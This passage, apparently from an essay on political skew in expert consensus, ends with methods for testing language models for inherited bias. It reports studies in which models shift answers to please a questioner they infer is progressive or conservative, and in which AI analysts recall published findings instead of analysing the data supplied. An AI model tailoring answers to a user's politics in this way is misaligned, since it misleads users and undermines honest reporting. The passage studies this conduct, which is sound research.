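Forecasts of measurable quantities avoid most of these problems, because the experts cannot influence the outcome by choosing a questionnaire. Climate science is the best example. Critics have long suspected that climatologists exaggerate warming because they favour regulation, and enough time has passed to compare climatologists' early projections with measured temperatures.

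In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched it within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail because the climate responds differently from the model or because people emit more or less greenhouse gas than the modellers assumed. Only the first is a question for climatologists. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the planet's energy balance with how much actually occurred. On that measure, 14 of the 17 models were consistent with observations. The main scenario in a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA had warmed about 50% too fast, mostly because Hansen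 expected more methane and refrigerant gases than people released.

Even without that adjustment, which a critic might regard as an excuse, some projections were too high and others too low. A political motive to exaggerate would have made them mostly too high. The earliest projections were also risky, because global temperature had shown no clear rise for about three decades when scientists made them, and extending the recent trend would have given the wrong answer. Later successes are less impressive, because by the 1990s extending the trend of the previous twenty years would have worked fairly well.

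All the people who made this comparison were climate researchers, and one of them, Gavin Schmidt, directs the NASA institute that produced several of the projections. Anyone can repeat their arithmetic, though, and the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the thermometer records, had already set up a group at Berkeley to reanalyse them. Some of the group's money came from a foundation of the conservative businessman Charles Koch. In 2011 the group confirmed that the land had warmed about as much as earlier researchers had said. The following year Muller announced that he had changed his mind and thought humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

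The record includes errors a critic could use. Climate models have tended to overestimate warming high in the atmosphere above the tropics, although older ones underestimated how quickly Arctic sea ice would shrink. Around 2019, several new models predicted much more warming than their predecessors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave those models less weight in its 2021 report because they matched past temperatures poorly. A community with a high *b* could easily have accepted the more alarming figures.

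These results strongly suggest that *b* was low for the claim that greenhouse gases would warm the planet at roughly the predicted rate. They do not apply to estimates of how much economic damage the warming will cause, which cannot be measured as directly as temperature, or to the question of how much people should pay to prevent it.

Social scientists' forecasts are harder to use in this way. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts and found that whether they were liberal or conservative made little difference to their accuracy. The consensus could still be skewed in a field with few conservatives. If liberals tended to err in one direction and conservatives by the same amount in the other, the two groups would be equally accurate, but the average forecast would keep most of the liberals' error.

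### Medical bodies in different countries

A question that divides American parties may have different politics elsewhere. Bodies in several countries have considered the same research on medical treatment for young people with gender dysphoria, distress at a mismatch between their sex and their sense of their own gender. The main treatments are puberty blockers, which halt puberty, and cross-sex hormones, which bring on some physical characteristics of the other sex. In the United States, support for these treatments is associated with the left.

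Most systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the relevant studies and grade their quality, have found the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones weak. Researchers at the University of York carried out two of the most detailed reviews for the Cass Review, commissioned by England's health service and published in 2024. They rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers as high quality, and could draw no conclusion about the drugs' effect on dysphoria or mental health. They rated only one of 53 hormone studies as high quality, but moderate-quality studies suggested that hormones might improve some aspects of psychological health in the short term. Swedish and Canadian reviewers also found the evidence to be mostly of low or very low certainty. A review ordered by Utah's legislature reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025.

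Medical bodies and governments have responded to this evidence in different ways:

- **Finland** made psychological support the first treatment in 2020 and allows hormones case by case.
- **Sweden's** National Board of Health and Welfare judged in 2022 that the risks probably outweigh the benefits for the group as a whole, and limited treatment to research and exceptional cases.
- **England** stopped prescribing puberty blockers routinely in 2024, and the British government made a ban on new prescriptions outside research indefinite that December. The Cass Review advised extreme caution over hormones before 18.
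- **Germany, Austria and Switzerland** have a joint guideline from 2025 that allows blockers and hormones after careful individual assessment. Its authors based it on expert agreement because they thought the evidence too thin for a stricter kind of guideline.
- **In the United States**, the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (2022) and the Endocrine Society (2017) recommend the treatments for carefully assessed adolescents. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support in 2023 while ordering a systematic review. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised delaying surgery until 19, and the American Medical Association agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood.

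The US health department published its own review in 2025, which found very low certainty about the treatments' benefits and favoured psychotherapy. President Trump had already ordered the government to end support for the treatments, so the department was under political pressure to reach that conclusion.

Comparing countries helps to separate judgments of the evidence from recommendations about treatment. Reviewers in countries with different politics mostly agree that the research is weak, so American conservatism is a poor explanation for that judgment. Finland and Sweden changed their guidance under centre-left governments, and in Britain a Conservative government introduced the ban on puberty blockers and a Labour one extended it. American bodies that described the benefits as well established therefore probably claimed more than the studies could support. Politics may have contributed,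 since documents released in a lawsuit showed that the World Professional Association for Transgender Health removed minimum ages from its 2022 guideline after pressure from the American Academy of Pediatrics and an official in the Biden administration.

A treatment may still work even if the evidence of its benefit is weak. Supporters of the treatments point out that much of children's medicine rests on evidence of similar quality. They add that a conventional trial is difficult because patients can tell from their own bodies whether they received the drug. Withholding treatment also has irreversible effects, since puberty continues. Critics reply that the treatments can affect fertility and bone growth, and that some of the young people might have come to feel differently without them. In 2025 several of the Canadian reviewers objected to people using their findings to justify bans. Doctors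 who agree on every number can still disagree about which risk is worse and how much weight to give a fifteen-year-old's wishes.

Counting the organizations on each side would repeat the mistake of treating correlated experts as independent. The York researchers found that most of the guidelines they examined drew on early versions of those from the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health. Health authorities in the cautious countries have also read one another's reports.

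### Private and public answers

Researchers can also compare what experts say in public with what they say anonymously or in private. A large gap suggests that some experts are hiding their doubts. Clark and colleagues' survey of psychologists and the virologists' private messages about COVID-19 are the best evidence so far of such gaps on sensitive questions.

Experts may not trust a promise of anonymity, so survey researchers sometimes use a method that protects them even from the person asking. Each expert tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever they believe, and on tails they answer truthfully. If a share *y* of the group answers "yes", then

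share who hold the view = 2 × *y* − 1

If 62% answer "yes", for example, about 24% hold the view, but nobody can tell which experts do. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 experts, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

This test can detect whether experts are withholding their views, but not whether those views are biased. If nearly everyone in a field sincerely holds the same mistaken view, their private and public answers will match. Where the answers differ, the private doubters may be wrong.

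### Getting opponents to agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, researchers who disagree design a study together. They write down what each side expects, agree on fair data and measures, and decide how to analyse the results before seeing them. Then they publish together, whichever side turns out to be right. This removes much of the freedom that teams had in the immigration experiment.

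One of the researchers who studied replication with Reinero, Jarret Crawford, had co-written the paper in which Duarte and colleagues warned about psychology's politics. In Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, Reinero and colleagues explain that they expected accusations of bias whatever they found, so they registered their plan in advance and recruited scientific rivals with different expectations.

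The method can also test a single disputed claim. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023), Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had disagreed in earlier work, examined whether American universities treat women on the tenure track unfairly. They found that women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and had an advantage in hiring. They also found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, although the pay gap was smaller than often claimed. Neither political side would have chosen these findings, and the one on hiring contradicts a common view in universities.

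A joint result like this is good evidence that a conclusion does not depend on one side's choices. It can still mislead if the opponents share an assumption, or if only moderates on each side agree to take part. The method also needs a qualified opponent, and a field with almost no conservatives may not have one.

### Which tests work best

A test for political skew is useful to the extent that a skewed consensus and a sound one would probably produce different results. By that standard, the best test is to check a risky forecast against a measurement that both sides accept. If climate scientists had reached their conclusion for political reasons, they would have needed luck to predict half a century of warming. Adversarial collaboration is the next best test because it gives a sceptic a say in the design, though people still have to interpret the results.

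Replication is the strongest of these tests and is useful for large groups of findings, but it would miss a modest skew and most shared assumptions. Comparing countries is nearly as good. It can show that a national body has overstated its evidence, but it can't settle what is true. Comparing experts by their politics is weaker, because the results depend on who joined the field and can't show which side is wrong. Private surveys and tests that swap names are the weakest. They reveal pressures that could produce a false consensus, but those pressures could be just as strong when the consensus is true.

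The tests work best on questions that researchers could eventually have answered without them, and many contested questions are not like that. Researchers cannot rerun American history without slavery to measure how much of today's racial wealth gap it caused, or observe how crime would have changed since 1990 under a different approach to prisons. They also cannot yet know how present immigration will affect trust between neighbours in fifty years. Experts of every political persuasion may draw on the same incomplete records, and opponents may not be able to agree on what result would settle the question. One careful person could then put *b* at 0.05 and another at 0.5, and no available test would show who was closer.

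## Testing the model for inherited skew

Researchers can test a model more freely than they can test a profession. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and choose questions whose answers they already know. But most of the tests AI companies have published measure whether a model treats the two political sides alike, and a model can do that while still making factual errors that favor one side.

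### What developers measure now

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on the Mexican border, for example, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

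Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

In OpenAI's evaluation, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts drew more bias from the models than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations. The evaluation excluded replies that use web search, where the choice of sources can also introduce bias.

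Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to matched requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about the Republican alternative. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies in a pair show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

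Such scores depend on how strictly one defines equal treatment. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects, such as socialism with capitalism or Obama with Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. GPT-5.5 judged each pair of replies for differences in tone and framing, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques. In one example, a model criticised Christianity at length but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and offered criticism of particular doctrines and movements instead. The leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistency of tone. GPT-5.5 was itself one of the models judged, but Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

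### Why equal treatment is not accuracy

Suppose one user asks a model for the best case that immigration weakens support for welfare, and another asks for the best case that it doesn't. The model passes this test by writing two equally good essays. A third user asks what the effect is, and the model replies that there is none. If immigration in fact modestly reduces support for welfare, the model has made an error that favors the left. The paired essays would not reveal this error because neither contained the model's own answer.

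An accurate model could also fail the evaluation. A request for research supporting the claim that vaccines cause autism deserves a more sceptical reply than a request for research against it. A grader who wants similar strength of evidence in both replies would have to mark the accurate model down or make an exception for settled questions. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the evaluation's three scores measures it.

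OpenAI's evaluation penalises one-sided coverage only on subjects where several legitimate views exist. The grading model has to decide which subjects those are, with help from the company's instructions and sample answers. If experts have declared a question settled, a grader that learned from their writing will probably treat it as settled too, and give a one-sided reply a good score whether or not the experts are right. The evaluation therefore can't distinguish a skewed consensus from a sound one.

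### Models guess who is asking

Academic studies more often give a model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of voters. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that the results depend partly on who the model infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel put three sets of questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with no information about the questioner and then with an added sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without that information, all six models leaned left on all three sets.

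The table gives results for the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 of the most divisive, in which the researchers asked each model which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| Stated politics of the questioner | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' | How often the model named the Democratic answer as the one the questioner wanted |
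|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel found that introducing the questioner as conservative changed the models' answers about eight times as much as introducing the questioner as progressive. When asked to describe an unidentified questioner, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard questionnaire partly measures how a model adjusts to a questioner it takes to be on the left.

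The models may also have treated the conservative introduction as a request for a conservative answer, and the researchers accept that this probably explains some of the shift. A model's report of what the questioner wants may not reflect how it produced its own answer. The lean also remained when the researchers introduced the questioner as someone less academic. For a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved only slightly or not at all.

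Most of these questions ask for opinions, so the answers can't be factually wrong, but the finding also matters for tests of factual skew. If a model's answer to whether immigration weakens support for welfare is yes for conservatives and no for progressives, its errors come at least partly from tailoring answers to please users. An error inherited from experts should appear whoever is asking. Researchers can check by repeating each factual question and changing only the user's stated politics.

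### Reversing a study's conclusion

The experiments on peer reviewers, which changed only a study's conclusion, are easy to adapt to models. A researcher describes a study's sample, measures and analysis, then adds one of two opposing results, such as that immigration reduced support for welfare or that it had no effect. The researcher gives the model each version in a separate conversation and asks it to rate the quality of the methods from 0 to 10. After a few hundred studies, the researcher compares the average rating for results that fit the experts' politics with the average for results that conflict with them.

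A gap would mean that the model rates identical methods differently depending on their results, as the liberal psychologists did in 1975. But as with human reviewers, the cause might be how surprising the result is rather than its politics. The researcher therefore also needs studies on non-political subjects, each in one version with an expected result and another with a surprising one. If congenial results raise the rating by 0.6 points on political subjects, and equally expected results raise it by 0.4 points on other subjects, only the remaining 0.2 points suggest political skew.

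This test is a proposal, but *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2026) reports a related one. ChatGPT scored 1,490 sociology articles from their titles and abstracts, using the guidelines for Britain's national research assessment. In some runs it was told that it belonged to the same school of thought as the article, and in others to a rival school. Compared with a neutral ChatGPT, one assigned to the same school gave only slightly higher scores, while one assigned to a rival school gave substantially lower scores in some cases. The study varied the reviewer and not the articles, so it showed that ChatGPT can be partisan when assigned a school. The reversed conclusions would test whether it is partisan without being assigned one.

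### Changing the source of a claim

Another test keeps the claim the same and changes its stated source. Germani and Spitale (2025) used this method in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics, including vaccination, climate policy and the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no source. In the others, the stated source was a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

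When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly all combinations of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in Deepseek, which is Chinese. In one case, Deepseek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", because the model predicted that someone from China would reject independence.

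In *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, Spitale concludes that there is no "war of ideologies" between models. The models' high agreement when no source was given supports that only in part. They were rating text that they or similar models had written, and four models that had all learned the same skewed consensus would also agree.

Germani and Spitale varied the stated author's nationality and whether that author was human. A researcher testing for inherited skew would instead attribute each claim to nobody, to an expert body such as a national academy, or to a body with different politics, such as a conservative think tank. Half the claims would suit the left and half the right, and the model would start out about equally unsure of both sets.

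An expert's name will probably raise agreement, as it did when Bajaj and Tiganj attached one to answers at random. This is ordinary deference, so the useful comparison is between the increases for congenial and uncongenial claims. If the academy's name raises the model's confidence from 50% to 75% on congenial claims but only from 50% to 65% on uncongenial ones, the model is deferring selectively, which would add its own skew to any that the experts have.

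Equal increases would mean that the model treats the experts as politically unbiased. A model that allowed for their politics would raise its confidence more on uncongenial claims. With the values used earlier and a *b* of 0.2, its confidence should rise from 50% to 95% on an uncongenial claim and to 79% on a congenial one. This version of the experiment is still a proposal, though it needs little more than new labels.

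### Raw data against an expert summary

A model that defers too readily might repeat experts' conclusions even when given data that contradict them. To test this, a researcher can invent a survey of an imaginary country in which immigration clearly reduces support for welfare, and give it to the model with an expert summary that reports no effect. In a second version, the data show no effect and the summary reports a decline. The researcher asks what this survey shows, rather than what effect immigration has in general, because one dataset might be a poor reason to reject a whole literature.

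If the model reports the data correctly 80% of the time when the false summary is uncongenial but 60% of the time when it is congenial, the 20-point difference is skew. If the model is correct 60% of the time in both cases, it defers too much but shows no political skew.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI systems as data analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. In early runs, some systems recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing the data supplied. In response, the researchers had another model read the full record of every run and reversed the hypothesis in one of their three tasks. Invented data would make such recall easy to spot, because the remembered answer would be wrong.

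Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave the data from the immigration experiment to copies of a Claude-based analyst. They assigned 20 copies a belief they label pro-immigration and another 20 the opposite belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each copy tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. Their final estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or two percentage points of public support.

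Miao and colleagues describe this as 72% of the ideological gap between human teams. They labelled a team anti-immigration if it expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, and pro-immigration if it didn't. But in the original experiment, researchers' expectations had little to do with whether they favoured immigration. The 72% is therefore better evidence of how expectations affect an analysis than of how politics does.

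The study shows that a skewed analysis can look sound. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another model. A majority of human reviewers passed 78% of a sample of 40 reports. Someone who reads only a model's final report could easily miss the skew, so a test should also examine the analyses the model tried and dropped.

Copies with no assigned belief are the most informative about inherited skew. Miao and colleagues ran 20 of these but pooled their analyses with the others'. Reporting them separately would show which side the unprompted model resembles. Such copies could also analyze the shuffled data, in which the researchers had broken the link between immigration and attitudes, so the right answer is close to zero. The two opposed groups still differed by 0.008 on this data. If copies with no assigned belief consistently found a positive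 or negative effect there, the model itself would be the likely source. At the study's rate of $1.68 a run, 20 runs would cost about $34.

### Removing a class of sources

Researchers can also test how much a model's answers depend on a particular kind of source by removing that source. This is easiest when the model retrieves documents to answer questions. Suppose a system answers 200 questions using a collection of journal articles, newspapers, government statistics and statements by professional associations. The researcher then removes the associations' statements and asks the same questions again. Because losing any material may change some answers, the researcher also does a control run, with the statements restored and an equal number of documents removed at random.

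If the answers move to the right only when the associations' statements are missing, those statements had been moving them left. That effect could come from skew or from good evidence that the other documents lack. To tell which, the test needs some questions with known answers. If removing the statements moves the answers right and makes them more accurate, the statements were skewed, but if it makes them less accurate, the model was right to rely on the statements.

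Removing a source from training is harder. A developer has to train a second model without it, because nobody can reliably remove everything a finished model learned from sociology journals. The journals' conclusions would also remain in Wikipedia, newspapers and textbooks. Feng and colleagues did something easier and added partisan text to existing models. Their results showed that text can shift a model's politics, but not how much of a model's existing lean came from any one source. Both removal tests are proposals. Researchers could try the training test on small models first, though these may handle conflicting evidence less well than large ones.

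### Models trained on old text

Experts have sometimes agreed on claims that later evidence overturned. Today's models were trained on text about those reversals, so asking them reveals little about how they would have treated the consensus at the time. Several groups have trained models only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1930.

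One could instead instruct a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces prompts of this kind, which tell the model to assume it never learned about later events. Yakura and colleagues note that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on the question only indirectly. A modern model told to answer as if it were 1925 might avoid mentioning plate tectonics but still rate continental drift as more plausible because of it.

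The training data for a model built on old text may still include newer writing, such as a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for this that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how improbable a description of each event is under the model, and test whether the model can give the year. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can date the moon landing, its training data included later text.

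To test for deference, a researcher would first list claims that most experts accepted before the cutoff. The list would include claims that lasted, such as the germ theory of disease, and claims that were later rejected, such as the belief of many American specialists in heredity that "feeble-mindedness" was a simple inherited trait. The researcher would then ask the model how confident it is in each claim and compare the two groups. Equal confidence would suggest that the model accepted the consensus uniformly. Lower confidence in the rejected claims would suggest that it had picked up signs of weakness in the writing of the time, such as dissent or thin data.

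The researcher could then see whether the model was most overconfident about mistaken claims that suited the experts' politics at the time. Those politics are hard to match to today's parties (eugenics had both progressive and conservative supporters). A model whose training text stopped around 2010 would be more useful here, because American social science already leaned left and many of psychology's failed replications were still to come. The researcher could take findings that later failed to replicate and check whether the model was more confident in the liberal ones than the conservative ones.

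A method already exists for training models only on text from before a cutoff date, but using them to test for inherited skew is a proposal. Yakura and colleagues used one such model, Talkie, to study how talking to it changes people's view of the past. They point out that no available modern model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff date. Talkie is also much smaller than leading models, so a failure to doubt a weak consensus might just reflect limited ability.

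### Scoring answers against events

The most direct test asks a model factual questions that measurement has since settled, and checks whether its mistakes favour one side. For example, a city cuts its police budget, and the question is whether homicides will rise or fall the following year. A rise suits the right and a fall suits the left. The model gives a probability for each answer, and the researcher calculates

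signed error = *p* − *t*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer that suits the left, and *t* is 1 if that answer proved true and 0 if it proved false. A positive error is too far left, and a negative one too far right. If the model gave a fall a 40% chance and homicides rose, its signed error is +0.40.

The sign of a single error doesn't show whether a model is skewed, because any model that is less than certain errs away from the true answer. The researcher therefore groups the questions by which political side the true answer favors, averages the signed errors in each group, and adds the two averages. Ordinary uncertainty cancels out in the sum, as in the first row of this invented example.

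| Model | Average error when the truth suits the left | Average error when the truth suits the right | Gap (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain but unskewed | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Skewed to the left | −0.20 | +0.32 | +0.12 |

The second model gives the true answer an 80% probability on average when it suits the left, but only 68% when it suits the right. To judge whether such a gap could be chance, the researcher needs to know how much the errors vary. If their standard deviation in each group is 0.35 and there are *n* questions in each group, the standard error of the gap is

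0.35 × √(2 / *n*)

With 100 questions a side, the standard error of the gap is about 0.05. A gap must be roughly twice that, or 0.10, to be statistically significant, so the gap of 0.12 just passes. With 400 questions a side, the threshold falls to about 0.05. The test would still miss a true gap at the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about 0.14 with 100 questions a side or 0.07 with 400. Errors on questions about the same subject tend to be correlated, so 100 questions about crime in one city would be only as informative as far fewer unrelated ones.

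Using equal numbers of questions whose true answers favor the left and the right can make a well-calibrated model look skewed. Suppose the left's answer is true on 70% of the questions in some field. A model with only this information should give the left's answer a 70% chance on each question. Its average error will be −0.30 when the truth favors the left and +0.70 when it favors the right. The gap in size is +0.40, even though 70% is the best estimate the model could make from that information.

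To avoid calling that skew, the researcher should choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and also report the plain average error over all of them. In this example it is 0.7 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.70, which is zero. The average will be near zero for a model that leans left because the evidence does, and positive for one that leans further left than the evidence warrants. Choosing the questions in advance also prevents the model from remembering the answers, provided its training data ended before the events and it has no web access.

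The same questions can show whether a skew came from the experts. If specialists also forecast the answers and their errors lean left about as much as the model's, the model probably inherited its skew from them. If only the model's errors lean left, the cause is more likely how the developer trained it.

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' modest overall lean was the net result of strong positions on both sides. The researcher should therefore calculate the gap for each topic. With eight topics and 100 questions a side, that takes 1,600 questions. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's evaluation includes a test of this kind, so it too remains a proposal.

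### Who chooses the questions and grades the answers

Someone has to choose the questions and decide which side each answer suits, and both decisions take political judgment. Experts and models will look reliable if many of the questions are about climate and vaccines, and gullible if many are about failed social programmes. Experts may also be least likely to be skewed on questions that measurement can settle within a year or two.

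The labels can also be wrong. Even on immigration and welfare, it is unclear which answer suits the left. A panel from both parties could label the answers and discard any question its members disagree on. If 10% of the remaining labels in each group are wrong, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth. The gap of 0.12 in the example would fall to just under 0.10, which is not statistically significant with 100 questions in each group.

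A model's answer needs no grader if it is a probability, but people usually ask for explanations, which do need one. Researchers often use another model as the grader because it is quick and cheap. The choice of grader can affect the result even when politics plays little part. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a school trial in which eight models scored the children's writing in place of trained people. The estimated benefit of the teaching programme depended on which model did the scoring.

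Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. When Anthropic checked its own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models may agree more often because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they learned from much the same text. The same doubt applies to Manzi's use of models to score academic abstracts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply stayed neutral by avoiding the request, and Claude did not.

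Some researchers rely only on changes in a judge's scores. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses three models as judges and assumes that any bias in their scores stays about the same across conditions. Subtracting one score from another removes the error if a judge places every reply one point too far to the left, but not if the judge is harsher on conservative arguments than on liberal ones, as a judge that had inherited the experts' skew might well be.

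Democrats and Republicans could grade a sample of the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the two groups' grades match each other but not the model's, the model's grading is probably at fault. If the groups disagree along party lines, there may be no score that both would accept as correct.

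## Correcting for a suspected skew

A developer who suspects but cannot prove that a consensus is skewed still has to decide how the model should answer. They could lower the model's confidence, or change what it reports or which sources it uses. Most of these changes improve the answers if the suspicion is right and make them worse if it is wrong.

### Discounting a congenial consensus

One remedy is to treat a consensus as weaker evidence when it suits the experts' politics. Under the likelihood-ratio formula, someone who started at even odds should be 95% confident after learning of such a consensus if *b* is 0, and 64% confident if *b* is 0.5. The developer has to guess which value is closer to the truth.

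| What the developer assumes | Model's confidence | Error if *b* is really 0 | Error if *b* is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* is 0 | 95% | None | About 30 points too high |
| *b* is 0.5 | 64% | About 30 points too low | None |
| Either is equally likely | 76% | About 20 points too low | About 10 points too high |

Suppose a city council asks the model about 100 claims of this kind, and acts on a claim only if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%. If the developer assumes 0.5 when the truth is 0, the council ignores all 100 claims, about 95 of which are true. In the reverse case, it acts on all 100, about 36 of which are false. Which mistake is worse depends on the subject. Ignoring a true claim about lead in drinking water could do more harm than paying for a few useless programmes.

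The likelihood ratio for a consensus that suits the experts' politics never falls below 1, however large *b* is. Learning how sociologists vote is therefore a reason to trust their agreement less, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what they say.

Nobody knows *b* for any field, and a developer who responds by applying one moderate discount to all of them could make most of a model's answers slightly worse while barely correcting the ones that need it. Suppose *b* is 0.5 in one field out of ten and 0 in the other nine. A congenial consensus picked at random from the ten then warrants 90% confidence, but a model that gives 90% everywhere will be about five points too low in the nine sound fields and about 25 points too high in the skewed one.

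A discount based on current politics would also let a party lower the model's confidence in any finding by attacking it. A developer can avoid this by asking whether a claim suited researchers' politics when they first accepted it, and by setting *b* close to 0 where risky forecasts have come true. But examining each question separately takes far more work than applying a general rule.

### Reporting the studies instead of the verdict

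A model can also describe the research and its quality without reporting the experts' conclusion. If a user asks whether immigration weakens support for welfare, the model could list which kinds of study find a decline and which do not.

This works well when an official body has gone further than its evidence supports. For example, a user who saw only one country's guideline on puberty blockers might not learn that most systematic reviews found the research weak.

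The same approach can mislead on settled questions. If researchers run 100 sound trials of a drug that does nothing, about five will find a statistically significant effect by chance. A model that describes two of those five beside two of the others makes the question look open. The model also has to choose which studies to mention, and a user will find a slanted selection harder to notice than a slanted conclusion. Unpublished results will be missing whichever studies it chooses.

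Many people also need an answer they can act on. A parent who asks whether to give a feverish child aspirin should hear "no" before any discussion of the research. On most questions, a model can give the conclusion first and then its basis. Leaving out the conclusion makes most sense where specialists disagree.

### Separating findings from recommendations

When an official statement combines a finding with a recommendation, a model can report them separately. Suppose a medical association writes during an epidemic that schools should stay closed because closing them slows infection. The model can cite the association as an expert source on infection, look elsewhere for evidence on how much the closures set back children's learning, and tell the user that the recommendation depends on how one weighs slower infection against lost learning.

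Separating the experts' findings from their value judgments does little harm even if the experts are unbiased, because the model still states the findings with the same confidence. For the same reason, it doesn't correct a skewed finding. It is also hard to do when one word expresses both a finding and a judgment. When a regulator calls a vaccine safe, it means that side effects occur at a certain rate and that the rate is acceptable. A model can give the rate and identify who judged it acceptable, though the reply will be longer.

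People seem to like neutral answers to value questions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans rate models' political replies, including some from models instructed to be neutral. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people considered the neutral replies less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. Hall warned that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral, or a correct one as not neutral.

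### Widening the sources

Consulting more kinds of experts helps if the new ones make different mistakes. Suppose sociologists and economists both endorse a congenial claim, and that *b* is 0.5 in sociology and 0.2 in economics. The sociologists' consensus alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises 50% confidence in the claim to 64%. If the economists reached their conclusion independently, the combined ratio is about 6.9 and confidence rises to 87%. If they repeated the sociologists' conclusion, confidence stays at 64%. Papers that come from other disciplines or countries, or use other methods, are therefore more useful than more papers from the same journals.

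A developer could instead balance the sources by politics, but this can lower their quality. Of the 94 popular American news outlets that Ceron and colleagues classified, 74 counted as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. A search system that cited each group equally often would cite the average right-leaning outlet 3.7 times as often as the average left-leaning one. That is an improvement only if the right-leaning outlets are about as accurate as the left-leaning ones. Selecting sources by their accuracy on past stories would be better, although the developer would then need a fair way to check those stories.

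### Training for consistent answers

Phan and colleagues found that leading models write about left- and right-wing subjects in different tones. They also trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be more consistent, using only about 1,000 prompts.

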